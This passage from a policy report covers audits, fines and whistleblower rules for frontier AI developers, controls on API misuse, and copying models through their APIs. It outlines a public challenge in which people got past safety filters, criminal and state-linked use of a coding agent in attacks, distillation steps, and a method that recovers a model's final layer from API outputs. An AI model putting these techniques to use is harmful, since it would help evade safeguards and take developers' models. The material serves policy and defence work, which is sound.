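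The required expertise is poorly suited to checking weight security. Someone who can test whether a model helps make a pathogen may know little about encryption keys or network settings. The act does require competence to perform the audit, and a careful developer should read that as including network security. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, there is roughly a year and a half between the signing and the first audits to build up the expertise.

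The bill sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer could hire its auditor in December 2028, receive the report the following June and publish it in July 2029, three years after the governor signed the law.

State officials may never see the full report. They can request it, but the bill lets the developer redact trade secrets and security details first. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The legislature should clarify whether officials can get the unredacted report, because developers are most likely to redact the details of weight security.

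### California's auditors and the EU's Model Report

California has instead passed laws about those who do the checking, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will oversee independent verification organisations that assess AI models, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. A March version, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, and required a state agency to handle reports of misconduct.

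Illinois requires an audit but keeps no list of approved auditors. California will keep one, although it does not require frontier developers to hire from it. A developer covered by the Illinois act could choose a firm from California's list, which would give outsiders a little more reason to trust the audit's result.

In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice writes its own Model Report, so this is still self-reporting. But the AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer must attach any available reports from outside security reviewers, subject to confidentiality, and generally has to update the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models. An official who reads several Model Reports can also compare them. If four developers state how many people can read raw weights and a fifth does not,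 the official can ask the fifth for that number.

If the answers are not good enough, the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and technical access to the model, including source code. These powers do not explicitly include inspecting buildings, but the Commission could learn what an auditor saw on the premises by asking a developer for its unredacted Illinois audit, which might contain details that Illinois itself does not have.

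### Whether a compliance audit tests security

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so vague promises are an advantage in the audit too. If a company set a limit of 20 people with access to raw weights and has 23, the auditor reports a deviation. A company that promised only "appropriate access controls" may pass with 500 people who have that access.

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the act as part of a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. This applies only to what the company has documented. An audit can catch a limit that exists only on paper, an access list that nobody has updated or a false public statement. These failures are common, as the defence contractors showed. But an audit does not establish whether ten professionals with €1 million could steal the weights.

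The auditor can go somewhat further, because the report must include a detailed assessment of internal controls. A determined auditor could use that assessment to describe weak protection even where the developer promised nothing better in its framework. But the act calls for recommendations on how to improve compliance, and a developer could object that advice on stronger security is outside the auditor's job.

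A better law would specify the kind of attacker the developer must defend against and require the auditor to give an opinion, supported by a penetration test, on whether the protection would stop that attacker. Auditors would resist, since nobody can certify that a theft will not happen. They could instead report what they tried, how far they got and what they left untested. Until the law changes, readers of an audit report can start with the section on methods. If it lists only documents and interviews, the auditor checked the paperwork without testing the protection itself.

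### How large a fine would have to be

Illinois has the same caps on penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Annual revenue | State cap, first violation | State cap, later violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
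| $500 million | 0.2% of revenue | 0.6% | €15 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | $150 million |
| $30 billion | 0.003% | 0.01% | $900 million |

A fine changes a purely financial decision if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. The hypothetical measure discussed earlier costs $50 million and spares the developer an average of $20 million in theft losses, so skipping it saves the company $30 million on average. If the regulator were certain to find out, a fine of just over $30 million would be enough. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $60 million, and with a one-in-five chance, $150 million.

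The state caps are far too low to remove the advantage. Even if detection were certain, it would take more than ten separate violations fined at the higher cap. The EU maximum reaches $150 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, so it could change the decision of a developer of that size or larger. It would be too low for a company with $500 million in revenue, however likely detection was.

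A developer could save money at first by skipping the audit. If the audit costs $2 million, a developer that refuses to hire an auditor in 2028 would be fined at most $1 million for that violation. The fine would be higher the next time, and the developer would have to explain to customers why it skipped the audit, which probably matters more than the fine.

In these calculations, doubling the chance of detection halves the fine needed to deter a violation. A regulator that can't get the legislature to raise the cap on fines may still be able to get more inspectors, which would raise the chance of detection.

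Mitch and colleagues sketch a steeper scale of fines for their strictest regime. Minor faults, such as late paperwork, would cost $100,000 to $500,000. Fines for critical faults would start at $10 million and might rise by $5 million a day until the developer fixed them, with total fines capped at, for example, 2 per cent of annual revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the fines would reach the $100 million cap after 18 days, and further delay would add nothing to them. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the cap would be $10 million, so the opening fine would already reach it.

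So the regime would also need a power to suspend operations, which Mitch and colleagues include. A company that earns $5 billion a year takes in about $96 million a week, so stopping its sales for two weeks would cost it more than the largest fine in their example. But a regulator would hesitate to stop sales, because that would also hurt the hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. Halting the training of the next model is a more credible threat because customers would lose nothing immediately.

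Most of the older regulators seldom used their harshest powers. They usually gave the company a list of faults and a deadline for correcting them. Mitch and colleagues suggest deadlines of 30 days for critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones. This approach suits a developer that wants to comply, but one that has decided to wait will correct the faults only if it believes the regulator would use its harsher powers.

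Publicity can add to the pressure on developers to follow their plans. The US health department lists every health data breach that affects more than 500 people on a public page known as the "wall of shame". The published Illinois audits could have a similar effect, at least if business customers read them before signing contracts.

### Auditors as a new route for leaks

Every outside check gives more people access to secrets. An auditor who reads the unredacted plan learns where the weights are, who can reach them and which servers lack protection. A firm that audits four developers holds that information about all four, and its own security may be weaker than theirs. The AI Office is an even more attractive target for attackers because it collects unredacted reports from every developer that has signed the Code.

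Auditors do not need the weights and rarely need copies of anything else. They can read documents on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows, so that the documents stay inside the developer's network. Penetration testers can try to steal a dummy file instead of the real weights. The developer can run the same background checks on auditors as on its own staff, and can show them the register of weight copies on a screen in a locked room.

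Strict security rules can also ruin an audit if they prohibit auditors from taking notes and let the developer keep every document. Auditors need evidence in case someone disputes their findings later, and under these rules the developer controls the only proof of its violations. One solution is to leave the evidence in the developer's building and let the auditor take a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint is useless to a thief, but it will no longer match if anyone alters the file.

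With these precautions, giving auditors access probably adds little risk compared with leaving the developer's claims unchecked, because a few auditors would join hundreds of employees and data-centre technicians who already have some access. Regulators should take more care over what information they collect. For example, an official who only needs to know that a limit on outgoing data exists and works should inspect it on site and not take away a record of the figure.

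### The OpenAI dismissals

It is harder to keep secrets without silencing the staff who might report a problem. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, traces the case to a September article about a design for OpenAI's Astra model that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of the researchers had exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, and those messages were reportedly set to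 disappear.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead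 of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak".

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A model's design can leak in a short message, and a company that ignored signs of such a leak would fail to provide the security that governments want. Disappearing messages make an investigation harder, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled. Constantin reports that the House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and wanted answers by 13 November.

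Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites the firings to argue against self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so is not neutral in the dispute. But the firings support the argument even if OpenAI is right, because the company investigated its own staff and holds most of the evidence. An independent body that could read the messages in confidence might clear the company or the researchers.

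### What the whistleblower clauses cover

California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI dismissed the researchers, and the Illinois act has a very similar whistleblower clause. Both prohibit a developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. In Illinois, the employee can also report to the state's emergency management agency.

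Neither list includes outside evaluators, independent researchers or journalists. Even if the three researchers' account is accurate, the California clause probably would not protect what they told METR or Greenblatt, though it might protect warnings they gave their managers. If they could show that such warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove it would have fired them anyway.

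The clauses also leave out many people who might notice a security failure. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the security team may qualify, but a storage engineer who finds an unlisted copy of the weights may not. Employees who aren't covered have to rely on general whistleblower laws. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage in California to late amendments.

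Those laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that many of the risks that worry AI staff are not illegal. They describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The newer state clauses protect reports of serious danger even when the company has broken no law, and they prohibit contracts that block protected reports.

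Illinois also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. The person who makes a report receives monthly updates, and the company's directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. But the bill does not fine developers for retaliation, and it does not let employees sue under it. An employee fired for reporting a problem would again need the state's general whistleblower law.

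A precise framework helps staff as well as auditors. If Larkfield publishes its limit on outgoing data and someone switches the limit off, an engineer can report a violation of the act. If Larkfield promises only "appropriate network controls", the engineer has to argue that the missing limit poses a catastrophic danger.

The EU protects whistleblowers more broadly. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive applies to contractors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act.

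American legislators could make a smaller change and add a developer's appointed auditors and evaluators to the list of people to whom staff may report. Auditors and evaluators have usually already promised confidentiality, so this would only slightly increase the risk of a leak. Developers could still discipline an employee who sent a model's design to a friend or a newspaper. They would also have to tell staff in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator and through which channel, so that employees who talk to evaluators as part of their job are not mistaken for leakers.

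## How to limit harmful use by API customers

Even a developer that follows its security plan perfectly still sells access to its model, and a few customers want to use it to do harm. Stopping them is harder in one way than stopping thieves, because the developer has to give customers access, and nearly all of them are harmless.

### What malicious customers do

Much of the evidence comes from the developers' own threat reports. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made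 a few main decisions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024.

Those numbers are small for services with many millions of users, but they include only the abuse that a company found and chose to publish. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a review by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. It considers the change in who can attack more important than the number of attacks, because AI seems to let people with little skill work at the level of much more capable groups. Counts by security companies that investigate attacks for victims are probably too low as well, because AI assistance often leaves no trace in the records of an attack, according to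 Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026).

Many attackers work without their own account at a frontier developer. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, published a warning about attacks with AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The agency attributed their low cost to ready-made hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a paid model without the developer's permission.

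The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their software's activity was conspicuous enough for defenders to detect easily. According to the NCSC, ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it saw. The warning, as Martin reports it, does not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. A regulator would want to know how many attacks used each, because controls on API customers can reduce resale but have no effect on downloaded models.

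### Before the first request

Many online services ask a new customer for little more than an email address and a payment card. For a stricter check, a developer can require a government identity document and compare its photograph with a live picture of the customer. If the customer is a company, the developer can also consult the business register and ask the company who owns it and what it wants the model for. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require an identity document from organisations that wanted API access to some of its most advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned customer who wanted 20 verified accounts at once would need documents from 20 people.

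This extra trouble is the main benefit of know-your-customer checks, since a passport doesn't show what its owner intends to do. The checks are cheap. Screening a million customers at $2 each would cost a developer $2 million. The bigger drawback is the loss of honest customers who give up or have no document that the developer accepts.

An identity check also cannot establish who uses the account afterwards. Programs access an API with a key, a long password sent with each request, and anyone who steals the key can use the model as the verified customer. Sophos reports that attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that passes requests to different companies' models, within 36 hours and targeted databases containing customers' keys. Developers can limit the damage by letting customers restrict each key to certain networks and a maximum daily spend.

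Most customers never need a model's most dangerous capabilities, so a developer can reserve those for people it has vetted. An ordinary customer might get help finding mistakes in their own code. After checking the employer and purpose, the developer might give a hospital's security team a version that also writes working attacks to test the hospital's network. OpenAI took this approach when it decided to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first.

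Vetting takes skilled staff, and it tends to favour well-known organisations. A two-person security firm may wait weeks for a tool that a large bank gets in a day. Approval also usually covers a whole organisation, so the developer has to rely on a company with 2,000 employees to decide which of them may use the stronger version. A developer can't always separate the dangerous skill from the useful one, because a model that can repair software can often attack it too.

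### While the customer uses the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters, usually smaller models that read each request and each answer and block those that look dangerous. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters against 10,000 artificial attempts to extract forbidden information about weapons. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, and added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got past the filters on all eight levels.

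Filters also refuse some innocent requests. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be up to 5,000 wrong refusals. Most would be a minor nuisance, but a few might interrupt a doctor, or a team responding to an attack.

Filters are weakest on questions that both defenders and attackers ask. Someone who asks how a hospital's billing program stores passwords may maintain that program. If the same account asks about the programs of 30 unrelated companies in a week, sending questions faster than anyone could type, that explanation becomes much less likely. Monitoring software looks for such patterns over days or weeks, and across accounts that share a payment card or a network address.

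To review customers' requests for harmful use, the developer has to keep records of them, which some customers will not accept. Businesses with sensitive data often negotiate contracts that bar the developer from storing their requests, which limits monitoring to automated checks as each request is processed. If a customer buys the model through a cloud company, the developer may never see the requests, so the developer's contract with the cloud company should state which of them does the monitoring.

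### After the developer finds abuse

When reviewers confirm that a customer is doing harm, the developer can close the account, cancel its keys and look for other accounts the same person controls. Anthropic took about ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign. It closed accounts as it identified them, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

Closing an account quickly protects the next target, but it also alerts the attacker before the developer has found the attacker's other accounts. If an attack on a real victim is under way, the developer should usually stop it immediately, even if that means learning less. Waiting is easier to justify when the customer is only preparing an attack.

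A customer banned by one developer can apply to another the same day. Developers can reduce this problem by warning each other and sharing the customer's network addresses, payment details or method of misuse. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses.

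Shared warnings also spread mistakes. Suppose five developers each independently flag 1 per cent of innocent customers, and a flag from any one of them leads all five to close that customer's accounts. An innocent person who uses all five then has a 4.9 per cent chance of losing every account. A developer that receives a warning from a competitor should therefore investigate before closing an account. Companies also need to know that they may lawfully share a customer's details, because lawyers who are unsure will often advise them to say nothing.

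### Why most alarms are wrong

Larkfield AI, the fictional developer in the sample security plan, has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people who plan serious harm. Its detector catches 95 per cent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

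If Larkfield closed every flagged account automatically, it would lock out about 105 innocent customers for each malicious one. If a person instead spent 15 minutes reviewing each alarm, the work would take about 2,500 hours, or 18 full-time reviewers for a month, and the detector would produce more alarms the next month.

Detecting every malicious account would add only five correct alarms and leave all 9,999 false ones, so Larkfield would do better to reduce the false alarms or the number of accounts it monitors. The table compares some ways to do so. In the rows with a second check, Larkfield re-examines each flagged account using a method that keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and only 2 per cent of the innocent ones.

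| What Larkfield does | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one detector on a million accounts | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Improves the detector so it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Adds a second check | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| Gives the risky capability to only 5,000 vetted accounts, 10 of them malicious, and watches those | 9 or 10 | 50 | 16% |
| Combines vetted access with the second check | 9 | 1 | 90% |

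Vetted access and monitoring work much better together than separately, provided the other 995,000 accounts cannot do serious harm with the weaker version. The second check may perform worse than the table assumes, because its errors are unlikely to be independent of the first check's. For example, almost any detector would flag a professional security tester, whose work resembles an attack. But reviewers who can see the tester's verified employer and contract could settle such a case in minutes.

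All these figures depend on the guess that 100 accounts are malicious. If the true number were 1,000, the first row would have 950 correct alarms and the share would rise to about 9 per cent. Nobody outside the developers can make a good estimate, and the developers may not know either.

### What a rule should require

A government that punishes developers only for missing abuse will encourage them to close accounts on weak evidence. American financial institutions face a similar incentive because they can be penalized for failing to report suspicious activity. They filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could follow up.

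A rule on API misuse should therefore treat temporary restrictions differently from permanent closure. It could allow software to slow an account down or suspend a dangerous capability within seconds, but a person should review the evidence before the developer closes the account permanently. If the customer is a large hospital or a bank, the reviewer should also call them, because a stolen API key is a likely explanation for the misuse.

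The developer should tell the customer the reason for its decision and let them appeal to someone who did not make it. The developer can name the category of suspected misuse, such as "attempts to enter other people's systems", without revealing what triggered the alarm. Appeals also need a deadline, because a small company that has built its product on the model may not survive a three-month wait, even if it wins. Five working days for a first answer seems reasonable, and the developer can keep the dangerous capability switched off in the meantime.

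EU data protection law already gives individuals some right to human review when a purely automated decision significantly affects them. It is unclear whether losing an API account counts, and the right doesn't extend to companies.

Retention limits are harder to set because short ones protect privacy but make slow attacks harder to detect. OpenAI has generally kept API records for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, so a pattern that develops over three months would be hard to see. One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations after 30 days, keep a summary without the text for a year, and keep full records longer only for accounts that a reviewer has found suspicious. The rule should also set a final deletion date for those records.

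Finally, developers should report to the regulator each year the number of alarms, account closures, appeals and successful appeals. If customers win 40 per cent of their appeals, reviewers are closing accounts too readily. A success rate near zero could mean that reviewers rarely close accounts by mistake or that nobody reads the appeals, so an auditor should examine a sample of appeals.

### What the law requires now

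Commitment 5 of the EU Code of Practice requires developers that have signed the Code to adopt appropriate safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code lists eight examples, including filtering requests and answers, training a model to refuse, and limiting API access to vetted users. A developer can skip any of these without substituting an equivalent, although the Code's security appendix does require equivalents for the measures it lists. A developer could therefore sell to anonymous customers and still comply if its other safeguards were strong enough.

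The developer must justify its choice in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The report must describe every safety mitigation, including its limitations and how it meets the robustness test. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. One obvious condition to include is the discovery of a reliable way around the filters. The Code does not define "sufficiently" robust. Officials could make the term more precise by asking each developer how many hours skilled testers needed to defeat its safeguards.

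The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release but lets them choose the methods. Its examples include privacy-preserving logs and records of customers who break the terms of use. People who test a model's safeguards behave much like people who abuse it, so monitoring is likely to flag them by mistake. Signatories therefore promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules. Closing an evaluator's account because of the tests would presumably break that promise. The Code contains no similar protection for ordinary customers.

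The American state laws also require a large developer's framework to describe how it reduces catastrophic risks, but most misuse falls well below that level. The extortion of 17 organisations, for example, would fall far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may exclude an attack in which people make the main decisions, however much damage the attack does.

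The most relevant American guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, is still a draft. The institute, a part of NIST that has since been renamed, released this second public version in January 2025. NIST describes the contents as voluntary best practices and revised them after comments from more than 70 experts. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) summarises the scope, from identifying who might misuse a model, through testing and release, to monitoring, response and disclosure. The guidance is mainly for the company that first develops the model.

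The consultation on the draft closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version. A developer can cite the draft in its framework, but should specify the version and not call the draft a federal standard.

### Proposals for compulsory customer checks

None of these texts requires a developer to verify who its API customers are. American sanctions law prohibits sales to certain people and companies, which gives developers a reason to screen names, but a customer may be able to evade the screening by giving a false name. The proposals for mandatory identity checks mostly concern cloud companies that rent out computers.

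The oldest proposal is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the requirement would extend to foreign resellers, and that providers would also have to report when customers used their computers for large AI training runs.

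Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for reporting training runs. The identity checks are based on an older order, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, so the department could still revive them.

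The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposed rule defined the covered services incoherently, gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" identity programme needed, and did not account for how little some providers know about the final customer. The last problem also arises when customers buy access to AI models through intermediaries. A rule has to assign the identity check to whichever company deals with the customer directly, and require that company to answer the developer's questions.

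The government has since used export controls on chips to require customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or a list of arms-embargoed countries. Data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks on who owns or controls them.

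Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the list includes China and that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. The rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion rule and its control on model weights.

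The rule's threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier. But it applies to rented computing power and does not require a developer to identify customers who pay to use its models.

Bills in Congress would go further in some respects:

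- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins (2026) describe it as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that cloud providers must also have to identify their customers.
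- The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced on 26 June 2026, would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one sponsor as saying that it gives companies "the legal clarity they need" to report.
- A House bill of 25 June 2026 would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That would help officials decide which capabilities need vetted access, but it concerns the models and not the customers.

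Like the other pending bills, all three will lapse unless they pass by 3 January 2027. Some in the industry want compulsory checks. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, is campaigning for a federal requirement that cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud companies and can afford such checks more easily than its smaller competitors.

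### Objections to identity checks and monitoring

Monitoring means that software, and occasionally a human reviewer, reads what customers write, and some of those customers are lawyers, doctors or journalists. Collecting identity documents creates the further risk that they leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. A developer can reduce both risks by letting staff open a conversation only after an alert, recording each time they do, and keeping proof that a customer passed the identity check instead of the document itself. Even with these precautions, customers still have to trust the company, which supports limiting identity checks to riskier access.

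Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A student may have no accepted document, a new company has no track record, and some developers refuse customers from whole countries. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused companies with majority owners in China and other places where it does not sell its models. Nationality is a poor sign of intentions, and a criminal can set up an American company. A rule meant to prevent misuse should require developers to ask what customers want to do and to accept several kinds of proof, such as a letter from a university or a reference from an established client. Where the concern is a foreign government, restricting ownership makes more sense, but it still excludes many harmless businesses.

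The objection that attackers will move to open-weight models has the most evidence behind it. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that these models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets sold altered models and AI hacking services. An article in Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that found Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with closed models released about two months earlier, though weaker at finding and exploiting new flaws. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber.

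The objection is largely right for ordinary cybercrime. If a free model can already do the job, refusing an API customer only inconveniences them, and the NCSC's advice to fix basic weaknesses will prevent more harm. But illegal resellers exist, which suggests that some attackers still prefer closed models enough to pay for them. Large open models also need expensive computers, which most criminals would have to rent, so checks by cloud companies could catch some of those who switch to open models.

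The case for strict controls is much stronger for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. Each month that only vetted customers can use these abilities gives defenders more time to find and repair the weaknesses that a stronger model would expose. A rule could therefore require identity checks and close monitoring for these abilities, and let developers relax those controls once an open-weight model has them too.

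## How to stop rivals from copying a model through its API

Some customers who get around identity checks want to collect a model's answers and train a competing model on them. Each request may be harmless in itself, such as a question about statistics, so filters for hacking or weapons mostly let it through.

### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the one in training the student. A company that wanted a student to be good at repairing software might proceed like this:

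1. It prepares 100,000 tasks, each a faulty program with a description of the fault.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher through the API and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if the API shows it.
3. It runs the repaired programs and throws away those that still fail.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. Where the student gave a low probability to the teacher's next token, training adjusts the student's weights to raise it.

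The teacher can also score the student's answers. The student attempts each task several times, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes scoring requests from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

A distiller gets only text from a model, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets the model itself, including abilities that nobody has thought to ask about. The distiller also needs a decent model to start from, computers to train it on and engineers to choose the tasks, but may not need much text. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them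 into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A model trained on another model's answers learns some skills better than others. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the small models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and improved little on tasks that their examples didn't cover. DeepSeek had more success in January 2025 with its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained a smaller Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, and that model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from an American mathematics contest. The same starting model reached only 47 per cent after reinforcement learning without a teacher.

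Distillation therefore seems to work best for skills that a company can name in advance, collect examples of, and check. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also says that copies lack the full capabilities of the original but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

A copied model is less likely to inherit the original's safeguards than its abilities. The copy learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training examples include refusals, and a rival has no need to collect those. Anthropic warns that such copies could spread dangerous abilities without protections. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A rival could, however, add its own safeguards.

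### Recovering parts of the model itself

Researchers have also used an API to recover some of a model's actual weights. In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a method that exploits the last step of a language model. In that step, the model multiplies a list of *d* numbers by a table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* × *h*

Here *h* is the list and *W* is the table, which has one row per token and *d* columns. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and *d* is 1,024, every set of 50,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns. Someone who collects 2,000 sets of scores will find that only 1,024 of them are independent. That number is the model's width, which developers often keep secret. The scores also reveal the table, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

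Researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. At the time, OpenAI's API showed the probabilities of a few likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising the scores of a few tokens at a time, the researchers could get probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

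The attack exposes only the model's last layer. In a trillion-parameter model with a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that layer holds 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 per cent of the total. Some later work has focused on identifying models. In 2025, Matthew Finlayson and colleagues showed that each model's scores lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, which works as a signature that is hard to forge. They could extract the ellipse from small models but judged this impractical for large commercial ones. A developer can reduce the remaining risk by returning detailed scores only to customers who need them.

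### The campaigns of 2026

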